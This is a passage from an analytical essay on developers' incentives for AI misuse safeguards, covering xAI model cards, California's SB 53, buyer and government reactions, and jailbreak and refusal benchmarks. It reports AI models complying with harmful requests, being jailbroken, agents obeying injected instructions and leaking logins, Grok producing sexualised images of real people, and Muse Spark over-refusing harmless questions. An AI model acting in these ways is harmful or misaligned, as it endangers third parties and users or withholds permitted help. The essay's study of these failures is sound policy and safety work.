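Google and OpenAI had also attracted criticism that spring. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published a short model card about three weeks later, followed by a fuller one at the end of April. Some press accounts wrongly reported a delay of months. In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. The letter came four months after the fuller card, so it could only influence later releases.

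OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without publishing a card, on the grounds that it wasn't a frontier model. This was at least consistent with a promise that several leading developers, though not xAI, made to the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. According to Nolan, the promise covered only models more powerful than the current state of the art. This exemption is weak because each company decides for itself which of its models are exempt.

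Gemini 2.5 Pro is the closer comparison with Grok 4, because both were their developers' flagship models. Google's delay was about half as long as xAI's, and Google, unlike xAI, had published safety reports on earlier models. Marks's distinction between an incomplete practice and no practice was therefore fair in July 2025, even though it was convenient for Anthropic. It became less fair once xAI started publishing cards on launch day.

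### What California's law requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must now publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). A model card can serve as the report. The law defines a frontier model mainly by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't avoid the duty just by saying that a model isn't its best.

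The basic contents are modest and, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, include the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and the steps they took to follow their framework, among other things. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its framework. If xAI now broke its framework and denied it, it could face a penalty for the denial as well.

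xAI responded to the law directly. In a new framework dated 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with the act and adopted its definition of catastrophic risk. This covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, where the model gave expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

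In its framework, xAI commits to less openness than the law requires. It says only that it "may publish" certain kinds of information, including benchmark results that it would share with "relevant audiences" after major releases. The framework alone gives no firm reason to expect a public model card for the next Grok.

### Criticism, California or Europe

European law may also have influenced the timing. EU duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. A few days earlier, xAI had said it would sign the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice. The table compares how well each explanation fits xAI's behaviour.

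| What happened | Criticism | SB 53 | European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First card, August 2025 | Well | Poorly, since nobody had signed it yet | Well |
| Punctual cards, September and November 2025 | Well | Partly | Well |
| New framework, 30 December 2025 | Poorly | Very well | Poorly |
| Grok 4.5 card six days late, July 2026 | Poorly | Poorly | Fairly well |
| Punctual Grok 4.6 card, August 2026 | Fairly well | Fairly well | Well |

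xAI published the first card 36 days after Barak's post, about as soon as one would expect if rivals' criticism works. But it published its overdue framework on the same day, and it can't have written all of that in response to a few posts. The framework depends on a list of critical steps towards biological and chemical weapons, which xAI says it drew up with SecureBio, RAND and others, and that work had probably started before Grok 4 came out. Criticism may have led xAI to publish the card sooner, or to include results it would otherwise have kept private.

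SB 53 clearly explains the December framework but explains the model cards poorly. The two cards from autumn 2025 came out on launch day, before the law applied. Grok 4.5's card came out six days after launch, although the law by then required publication at or before deployment. SpaceXAI may have complied by publishing the required facts elsewhere, since the law doesn't require a model card. Benchmark scores on a launch page wouldn't have been enough, because a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments. For Grok 4.20, xAI could argue that a beta is a test and not a deployment.

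Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the National Law Review notes, and its $1 million fines are unlikely to deter the company. In the month Grok 4.5 came out, Quartz (2026) reported that SpaceX had agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, the coding company that helped train the model. Bonta was already investigating xAI when he described his plans for an AI accountability programme, but that investigation was about images.

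The dates of the safety cards fit the models' European releases surprisingly well. xAI's first card specifically mentioned that Grok 4 was available in the EU. The Grok 4.5 card is dated 14 July 2026, and Quartz reported that European users would have to wait until about mid-July for the model. The Grok 4.6 card is dated the model's launch day, which is also when it reached the European market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The European Commission's power to fine such developers was due to begin ten days before that launch. But three dates could easily match by chance, and European law doesn't force a company to publish a safety card. It mostly requires documents for regulators and business customers, plus a public summary of training data. Preparing these may mean that most of the work on a card is already done.

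Criticism most likely led xAI to publish the first card sooner, and later cards probably took less work to write, partly because regulators wanted similar information. The habit of publishing promptly lasted for two releases and then weakened. Embarrassment alone was probably not enough to sustain it, since xAI was late again a year later with a flagship model, although the delay fell from 42 days to six. SpaceXAI still published a card for Grok 4.6, even though its training summary describes the model as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, which could have given the company an excuse to skip the card, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

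Criticism of the missing Grok 4.5 card also seems to have been milder. Osmani, a software engineer who reviewed the model in July 2026, praised its value and wrote that safety and trust were the area he most wanted to see mature. He added that he would "love to see more published there".

### Publishing results without better protection

These dates don't show that Grok became harder to misuse. FAR.AI found its universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in the same week that xAI released the model's card. A year earlier, xAI added filters to Grok 4 about five weeks before it published anything about them. A developer can publish a safety document without improving its safeguards, or do the reverse.

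The critics of July 2025 asked mainly for evidence of testing, which a model card adequately provides. A demand that fewer attacks succeed in getting Grok to answer requests about chemical weapons would have been much harder to meet, and the company might have openly disagreed with it. SpaceXAI's September 2026 post on biosafety, which links to the Grok 4.6 card, describes the harm from refusing routine biological work as "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use." A company that believes this can publish every required document on time and still choose lighter filters than Anthropic's.

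Publication didn't close the gap in radiological and nuclear testing either. The August 2025 card made it clear that xAI had not evaluated Grok 4's abilities in that area. By July 2026, xAI was reporting that Grok 4.5 correctly refused 97.9% of dangerous radiological and nuclear requests with all its safeguards on. But that same month, FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in this domain, among others.

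## Whether customers and governments penalised weak safeguards

If buyers don't care about harm to strangers, a developer should lose very little business when testers expose its weak safeguards. By late 2026 testers had exposed enough weak safeguards to check this prediction. Some users, businesses and governments turned away from particular AI products, at real cost to the developers, but the reasons they gave were almost never about weapons.

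### Downloads after the R1 findings

Within weeks of DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025, security researchers reported that it had done poorly in their tests. By September, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had grown by nearly 1,000%, according to NIST. Use through hosted services grew too. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison received in its first month.

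These figures rule out a mass boycott but little else. R1 was new in January, so the growth started from a low base, and nobody knows how many people would have downloaded a safer R1. The totals would be the same if downloads would otherwise have grown nearly fifteenfold and the findings had put off a quarter of potential downloaders.

Users may also have been careless rather than selfish. CAISI found that AI agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, some of the diverted agents gave away the user's login details, which even a selfish user would want to avoid. This result can't have deterred anyone before CAISI published it at the end of September, but DeepSeek's popularity may simply mean that most people don't read security tests.

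Grok has sold less well. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, combines it with the social network X in one AI unit. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) gives the unit's revenue as $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its listing that June, the company admits that it has few customers for its AI products compared with some competitors. It isn't clear whether weak safeguards contributed, since xAI also started later than its main rivals.

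SpaceXAI promoted Grok 4.5 to businesses on speed, coding ability and price, evidently expecting these, rather than safeguards, to win customers. Axios reports a price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A customer using equal numbers of input and output tokens would pay about a quarter as much for Grok. With a price gap that large, the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newest filters add to computing costs would hardly affect anyone's choice.

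### What business buyers asked for

In 2026, many business customers objected to a safeguard, Anthropic's 30-day retention of traffic on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic wanted the records because attackers can split their work into requests that look harmless separately. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what security tools can detect. A filter that judges each request separately would miss the connection.

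As Anthropic told its customers, the rule affected only organisations with a zero data retention arrangement, under which the developer doesn't store their conversations. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. Anthropic had warned in an August risk report that it would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI did not follow, and that same month it previewed a safety system that worked without retention.

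Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. Anthropic launched two new models at the same time, but Constellation Research, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price*, considered the changes to retention and price the big win for customers.

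Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. The company consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the hundred largest American companies and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These customers objected for practical reasons. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and update contracts, and strict rules govern who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

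Under the new system, customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated monitoring still looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It sends warnings to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

This protects the customer's data very well. It also helps protect the customer's systems, because their security team would hear about a thief using stolen login details. It protects the public somewhat less. If one employee is planning an attack, the employer finds out and has strong reason to stop it. But if the organisation itself is the attacker, the warning goes to the attacker. That is unlikely at a large bank and more plausible at a shell company, so the public's protection depends heavily on which customers Anthropic considers eligible.

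Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready, which it expected later in the autumn. The real-time classifiers presumably stayed on, but Anthropic had still temporarily removed one misuse safeguard from some of its most capable models under commercial pressure, for customers who had done nothing wrong and had good reasons to ask.

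The announcement includes more than a dozen endorsements from customers and partners. They praise control over data, keys and logs, and none mentions biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic chose these statements to promote a data-storage arrangement, so the omission proves little. The policy change is better evidence, because large buyers got a leading developer to make it within three months. If they had cared as much about protecting the public from weapons, they could have put similar pressure on xAI or Google, but there is no sign of a comparable campaign. Claude's customers had less reason to start one, since Anthropic already had good filters.

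The retention rule probably cost Anthropic some sales, but it's hard to say how many. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which he considers disappointing by the company's standards. He mentions Fable's retention problem, but also unpopular Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and possible seasonal effects.

Any loss from weak safeguards would be just as hard to see. Suppose worries about misuse cost a developer 2% of its sales in a quarter when sales would otherwise have grown by 45%. Sales would grow by 42% instead, and nobody outside the company would notice. Businesses also rarely explain in public why they turned a supplier down.

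Avoiding even such a small loss could justify paying for a safeguard. In the earlier worked example, the firm needed just over $25 million a year in extra revenue to justify spending $50 million. That is about 0.04% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue, or about 0.8% of the annualised first-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI unit. Customers may therefore give developers enough reason to invest even if no lost sales are visible. But the lack of visible losses suggests that this incentive is too small for most managers to notice, in which case it won't influence them much.

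### Market shares and cloud hosting

Market shares are mixed evidence on whether customers penalised weak safeguards. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. All other developers, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, shared the remaining 12%. By that estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI, which did best in FAR.AI's later tests, together received about two thirds of this spending.

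Changes in market share over time are much harder to explain by customers penalising weak safeguards. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023, even though its safeguards had improved, while Google's share had tripled from 7%. Differences in coding ability are a likelier explanation for most of these changes.

Cloud providers can judge a model better than most buyers, and they have also been reluctant to reject them. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 within two weeks of its release. Microsoft later sold Grok 4 with a safety warning, and Google Cloud offers Grok 4.3. A warning in the catalogue is a mild penalty that may put off a few careful customers.

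Microsoft's treatment of DeepSeek shows that it took data security and propaganda more seriously than the risk of the model helping attackers. Brad Smith, the company's president, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because their data might end up in China and propaganda might influence the answers. Microsoft could avoid the data risk by running DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers, and it was already selling the model to customers that way. Hosting the model in an American data centre does not stop it from helping an attacker unless the host adds its own filters.

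### Why governments restricted DeepSeek

Several governments acted against DeepSeek much faster than they usually act against a technology company. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, names Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea and emphasises national security. The authorities themselves cited concerns about data and Chinese control.

| Government | What it did in early 2025 | Main reason given |
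|---|---|---|
| Italy | Its privacy regulator ordered a block on the app | DeepSeek had not adequately explained how it handled personal data |
| South Korea | Its privacy regulator had new downloads suspended, and several ministries blocked the app | Shortcomings under privacy law and fear of leaks |
| Taiwan | It told government agencies not to use DeepSeek | Information could leak to China |
| Australia | It removed DeepSeek from government devices | The company collected a lot of data, which a foreign government could demand |

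None of the four gave help with weapons as its main reason. A ban on official devices would do little about that danger anyway, because few attackers use government devices. To make misuse harder, a government would have had to act against the companies that host the model or the websites that distribute its weights.

DeepSeek responded to a penalty in South Korea, where downloads resumed in April 2025 after the company revised its privacy terms. The regulator had a specific complaint, a legal basis for it and a remedy that DeepSeek could carry out in a few weeks. No government had made a similar demand about R1's safeguards.

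The American government did add misuse to its case against DeepSeek that September. CAISI warned that DeepSeek's censorship and its security problems, including its weakness against jailbreaks, might endanger developers, consumers and national security. But such a warning penalises DeepSeek only if customers act on it.

### Federal contracts with xAI and Anthropic

The US government could also reward or penalise developers as a customer. On 14 July 2025, five days after xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety results, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received contracts with the same ceiling, so any differences in the four companies' misuse safeguards had no visible effect on the maximum amounts.

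The government reacted more strongly to Grok's posts on X praising Hitler, which appeared a week before the contract. *Wired* later reported that the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts. But in September, less than three months after the posts, the agency signed an agreement that offered Grok to federal bodies for 42 cents each over 18 months.

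Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Department that September to question its contract with xAI. A coalition led by the campaign group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government. Both complained mainly about Grok's hateful and unreliable answers, and Warren also raised Musk's possible conflicts of interest. Neither objection stopped the purchases. In January 2026, while several countries were investigating Grok's sexualised images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

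Anthropic fared much worse with the same customer. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, Nolan reports. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court found in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing.

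The dispute was over Anthropic's limits on the government's own use of its models, which are a separate policy from its safeguards against misuse by criminals and terrorists. Those safeguards had little to do with the dispute, and Anthropic was not being punished for having good ones. Still, another developer could reasonably conclude that the US government gives little weight to strong protection of the public, and that refusing a powerful customer can be very expensive. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could also lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

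Federal buyers attach conditions to contracts when their own information is at risk. SpaceX notes that contractors must meet the Defense Department's cybersecurity standards to be eligible for new awards. The government could require resistance to jailbreaks in much the same way, as FAR.AI has proposed. It would have some leverage over SpaceX, which earned about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies. But most of that revenue presumably came from rockets and satellites, which the government would find hard to replace.

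The administration has intervened in a model's release at least once. Axios reports that OpenAI initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Officials were probably reacting to the model's capabilities rather than to weak safeguards, since a GPT-5.6 model was one of the two best protected in FAR.AI's tests that July.

### Misuse in the listing documents

In 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic each filed a prospectus for a stock market listing, which required them to tell investors what could go wrong. Anthropic used 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages for this, and SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because SpaceX also had to cover the risks of its rocket business.

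Anthropic told investors that it would suffer if bad actors caused damage with its models or if its safeguards failed to prevent misuse. It mentioned chemical weapons and warned that misuse in biology could do more harm than past AI-assisted cyberattacks. It therefore expects to bear at least some of the losses from a catastrophe, as the inequality in the weak-incentive argument requires.

Anthropic also expects to suffer from its rivals' failures. Ortutay quotes its warning that a serious incident with any company's frontier model could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Amodei described, and here it appears in a document that could get the company sued if it misled investors. It gives Anthropic a selfish reason to complain about other companies' safeguards. But it also slightly weakens a rival's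 incentive to strengthen its own safeguards, because the whole industry would share the damage from that rival's mistake.

Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers usually encourage precautions by charging careless customers more, which works on shipping companies and chemical plants. If they can't cover the largest losses from AI, they can't use premiums to encourage safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse.

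SpaceX's warning about misuse is more general. The company tells investors that people have used AI for cyberattacks, privacy violations, illegal content and "activities that threaten people's safety". That passage doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons, although xAI had named biology as the area of highest concern in its Grok 4 model card. SpaceX also presents tighter limits on Grok as a business risk, warning that new laws, including California's and New York's, could force it to restrict features such as "less constrained modes".

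In a letter described by the advocacy group Encode, former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits warned SpaceX's future shareholders about "unpriced risks" from xAI's poor safety record. SpaceX, which had reportedly hoped to raise up to $75 billion, listed on 12 June and raised the full amount, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

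The letter had no obvious effect on the amount, but this isn't a clean test. The AI unit brought in only about 17% of SpaceX's first-quarter revenue, and investors who wanted the rockets and Starlink had to accept Grok as well. But the unit also accounted for about three quarters of the company's capital spending, so investors had good reason to examine it closely. Four days after the listing, one shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had not mentioned the departure of xAI's co-founders. That complaint was about management rather than misuse.

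### The penalties for Grok's images

Regulators can act quickly against a harmful AI model, as they did in January 2026. Users of X had been asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the resulting images showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days of the first international complaints. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations that month, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. By mid-January, the company had limited image generation to paying users and then restricted the editing of pictures of real people.

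The consequences continued after the company changed the feature. Ireland's privacy regulator opened a large-scale inquiry in February, and SpaceX disclosed class-action lawsuits in its prospectus. In April, The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that SpaceX had warned prospective investors it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. In the later version of the prospectus, SpaceX added that such a loss of access "has occurred in the past".

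The financial cost may also have been substantial. *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the company set aside about $530 million for probable litigation losses, partly because of complaints about the images. The article doesn't give the share related to Grok. But even a tenth would be about $53 million, slightly more than the $50 million safeguard in the earlier example and more than fifty times California's maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53.

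The image case differed from weak weapons safeguards in several ways that made punishment easier:

- Anyone could see the images, and the victims could complain. If somebody gets help with a nerve agent in a private chat, the future victims know nothing about it.
- Grok often posted the images on X under its own name, so nobody had to prove where they came from. Investigators might never learn which model an attacker had used, or whether it had made any difference.
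- The harm had already happened, and existing laws on privacy and sexual abuse covered much of it. Weak filters against weapons are mostly a risk of future harm, which few laws directly punish.

The officials who blocked Grok were protecting members of the public, many of whom had never used it. So governments will penalise an AI company for harm to third parties when they can see the victims. xAI made large changes within about two weeks once the consequences of waiting became obvious, which suggests it could have tightened its image filters earlier.

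Weapons safeguards may take longer to fix, and an equally visible failure would be far worse. Developers have caught some attempts in time. Ortutay notes that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. But a blocked attempt at one company doesn't create victims or lawsuits at another, and a company with poor monitoring might not know that anyone had tried.

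## Whether lagging developers caught up in 2025 and 2026

Developers can improve their safeguards even if nobody visibly penalises weak ones. A lagging developer can catch up by publishing the same kinds of safety documents as the leaders, training its model to refuse the same direct requests for dangerous help, or making the model as hard to jailbreak as theirs. Publishing the documents is easiest. Ordinary refusal training handles many direct requests, but making a model resist jailbreaks takes about a year of work if Gleave's estimate is right.

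Several testers now measure direct refusals in biology with the same set of questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 specialists wrote the 542 prompts that SecureBio uses to track models. A model for the general public should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144. The 398 include 249 on the narrow set of topics that could lead to a catastrophe and 149 on research that could be misused but that verified scientists should be able to ask about.

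A model that refused every catastrophic request and answered all the research questions would get an overall refusal score of 63%. Its developer might have chosen that policy, so a score in the sixties or seventies isn't necessarily a failure.

### Grok's own figures

xAI had largely caught up on documents by late 2025, although its later model cards were less punctual and less focused on safety. The table follows its safeguard results through four cards.

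| xAI's own measure | Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered when asked directly | 5–7% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests answered under jailbreaks | 0–2% | 0–2% | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Dangerous biology requests missed | 3% | Not given | 2.1% | 0% |
| Dangerous chemistry requests missed | 0% | Not given | 3.3% | 0% |

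The figures don't clearly show an improvement, because xAI changed what it measured. The biology and chemistry figures for Grok 4.1 cover only an input filter, while those for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cover the complete set of safeguards. xAI also reported that the Grok 4.1 filter missed 20% of biology requests and 12% of chemistry requests under prompt injection attacks. None of the three later cards repeats that test, so outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the worst weakness it had published. They also can't compare Grok 4.1 with earlier models, because xAI had mistakenly tested those only in English.

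Some of xAI's results got worse. On AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of the tasks, and Grok 4.20 with 30%. In xAI's automated audit, the rate at which its models cooperated with misuse in ordinary chat fell from 33% for Grok 4.1 to 14% for Grok 4.20. But the rate rose from 20% to 32% when a business's standing instructions to the model encouraged misuse. xAI said this was because Grok had become better at following such instructions.

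The best outside comparison of two Grok versions is from FAR.AI. Timm and colleagues found that in biology, ten of 500 expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Random attacks also produced more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI lists dedicated filters for both biological and chemical weapons, so a filter evidently wasn't enough in chemistry.

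### How the company and its critics can both be right

SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 answered 0.73% of forbidden requests under attack, while FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks. Both results can be true because SpaceXAI averaged over all its attacks, while FAR.AI counted the most effective ones.

A universal jailbreak had to work on at least 54 requests, or 15% of the 360 in FAR.AI's whole test. Suppose that 63 of the 1,000 attacks did exactly that and the other 937 always failed. The average success rate would be

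**63 ÷ 1,000 × 15% ≈ 0.9%**

This is close to SpaceXAI's figure.

Averaging can't explain the expert's results, though. By the same calculation, 385 universal jailbreaks among 500 attacks imply an average of at least 11.6%, about sixteen times what SpaceXAI reported. The company must have used weaker attacks, different requests or stronger safeguards. xAI describes its attacks as a broad and regularly updated set, but developers tend to do best against attacks they already know. The company also tested weapons refusals with every safeguard on. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6's extra filters run only on some of the services people use to reach the model. If the same was true of Grok 4.5, FAR.AI may have faced fewer filters than the company did in its weapons tests.

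Results in the next card hint that the choice of attacks matters. Between Grok 4.5 and 4.6, the share of requests answered fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on SpaceXAI's standard set of jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. The company may have trained against its own set, though changes this small could also be due to chance.

SpaceXAI's cyber test reverses FAR.AI's ranking. Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests, Grok 4.5 with 7.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Some of these requests could come from people protecting their own systems, and OpenAI may have decided to allow them. A model can comply with many borderline requests and still be very hard to jailbreak into helping with clearly malicious ones.

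In later outside tests, Grok 4.6's biology safeguards were strong but fell short of the 100% refusal rate that SpaceXAI reports. LatchBio's test included 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but hid a hazard in data files or behind misleading labels. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of these tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model exceeded 50% on both.

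Grok 4.7 became more permissive after its release. SecureBio found that Grok refused 88.5% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in early October 2026 and about 80% a month later, so it answered roughly 34 more of them. It was already answering about 97% of harmless prompts, and that share rose by at most a couple of percentage points, or about three prompts. Refusals fell because SpaceXAI's servers were blocking less often, so the company had probably loosened a filter. SecureBio had seen a similar pattern with Grok 4.20.

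### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google's progress is harder to trace because most of the evidence comes from different tests of different versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well behind GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HarmBench in 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, reached Google's early-warning level for CBRN weapons. Marshall and colleagues note that Google added precautionary safeguards to both Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although it judged both models to be below its critical level.

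The clearest improvement happened within a single model version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio ran BioTIER on it twice while preparing its paper, and the refusal rate rose from 46% to 74%. In the first run, all the refusals came from the model itself. By the second, a classifier on Google's servers blocked nearly all the refused requests. Google seems to have added or tightened a filter on a model that people were already using.

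This was probably a substantial change. At a 46% refusal rate, Gemini refused about 183 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Even if all of those were in the catastrophic group, it must have answered at least 66 of that group's 249 prompts. At 74%, it could have refused all 249, though the overall rate doesn't show whether it did.

A biology filter would also explain why FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in every domain except biology. FAR.AI tested the model around the start of July 2026, the same month SecureBio's paper came out, so Google may already have had the stricter filter in place.

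Gray Swan found Gemini 4 Neon somewhat easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's newest models, but FAR.AI measured Gemini 3.1 Pro differently, so the two results don't show whether, or how much, Google's safeguards improved between versions. Google had caught up with the leaders in having a framework, and its models were handling direct biology requests better, but they were still easier to jailbreak than the leaders' models.

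### Meta's 98% refusal rate

Of the lagging developers, Meta has the best claim to have caught up on refusing direct requests. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which runs its Meta AI assistant. Meta reported in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* that the model refused 98% of hazardous biology requests from BioTIER. If Meta used all 398 of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, Muse Spark answered about eight. The table compares this result with others from the same report. Higher is better in the first two rows, and lower is better in the rest.

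| Meta's test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Requests about chemical agents refused | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Risk score under attack (FORTRESS) | 20.3 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 29.8 |
| Attacks that succeeded over several turns (StrongREJECT) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
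| Cyber attacks that succeeded | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |

The name "bioweapons refusal rate" makes the 98% sound slightly better than it is, because the test includes research questions that legitimate scientists might ask. More importantly, the testers asked the questions directly. Under attack, Muse Spark did worse than the OpenAI and Anthropic models on both FORTRESS, which covers CBRN weapons as well as political violence and other crimes, and Meta's version of StrongREJECT, in which another model adapted its attack over several turns. StrongREJECT covers all kinds of forbidden content, so the 44.6% attack success rate is not specific to biological weapons.

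Meta disclosed these weaknesses itself, which makes its favourable results easier to believe. It also says outside red-teamers found a few valid jailbreaks, most of which it fixed in Meta AI before launch. The cyber result is impressive, although Meta designed the comparison and considered Muse Spark much less capable of cyberattacks than its rivals.

Some of the high refusal rate may come from excessive caution. Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0% of harmless requests in OR-Bench, a public test, compared with about 2% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Richter found that the model sometimes rejected a question because of a single word. By his notes, it also missed signs of bad intent in six of 11 borderline questions, fewer than Gemini but more than Claude or ChatGPT. His test was very small and mostly wasn't about weapons, but it shows that a filter can block harmless questions and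 still miss a suspicious one.

The exact ranking deserves little weight, because a lead of two or three points could disappear if the tests were repeated. In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, a later version of the model scored 95.4%, the same as Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 59.2% in one report and 61.5% in the other, and SecureBio got 46% and 74% for the same model.

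Meta has nevertheless improved a lot since its Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B failed almost all of Cisco's jailbreaking test. Part of the improvement comes from Meta running Muse Spark itself, which lets it screen traffic. It couldn't do this for downloaded copies of Llama. Meta also published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, which covers the next version in a similar format.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

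DeepSeek's successive models showed little sign of becoming harder to jailbreak. Outside testers' attacks succeeded on 100% of requests to R1, 94% to R1-0528 and at least 98% to V4 Pro. CAISI considered R1-0528 more secure than the later V3.1.

The tests used different attacks and requests, so the small differences between their results don't show a trend. But all three results are close to total failure, and a major improvement would probably have shown up in them.

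DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every dangerous request that FAR.AI made directly, but this isn't clear progress, because a small version of R1 had already refused nearly all direct requests in early 2025. DeepSeek had published an assessment of R1's safety but no frontier safety framework.

The evidence on Moonshot is even more limited. The government tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.6 and K3 each measured something different, so they can't show whether Moonshot improved.

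Meta's report also describes a test of how well models could manipulate people into giving up information. Rival hosted models refused too often to provide a useful comparison, so Meta used DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3. Those models evidently complied often enough for the test to work, although social engineering is a much less serious request than help with a weapon.

### Did the leaders move ahead as fast?

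Meta and Google narrowed the gap with Anthropic in how often their models refused direct requests for hazardous biology information. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused about 95% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts in Meta's tests, and SecureBio measured about 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 in the autumn. Anthropic had little room left to improve, so Meta could catch up and Google could get closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused only 75%, which shows that a company's models can resist attacks well without having the highest refusal rate.

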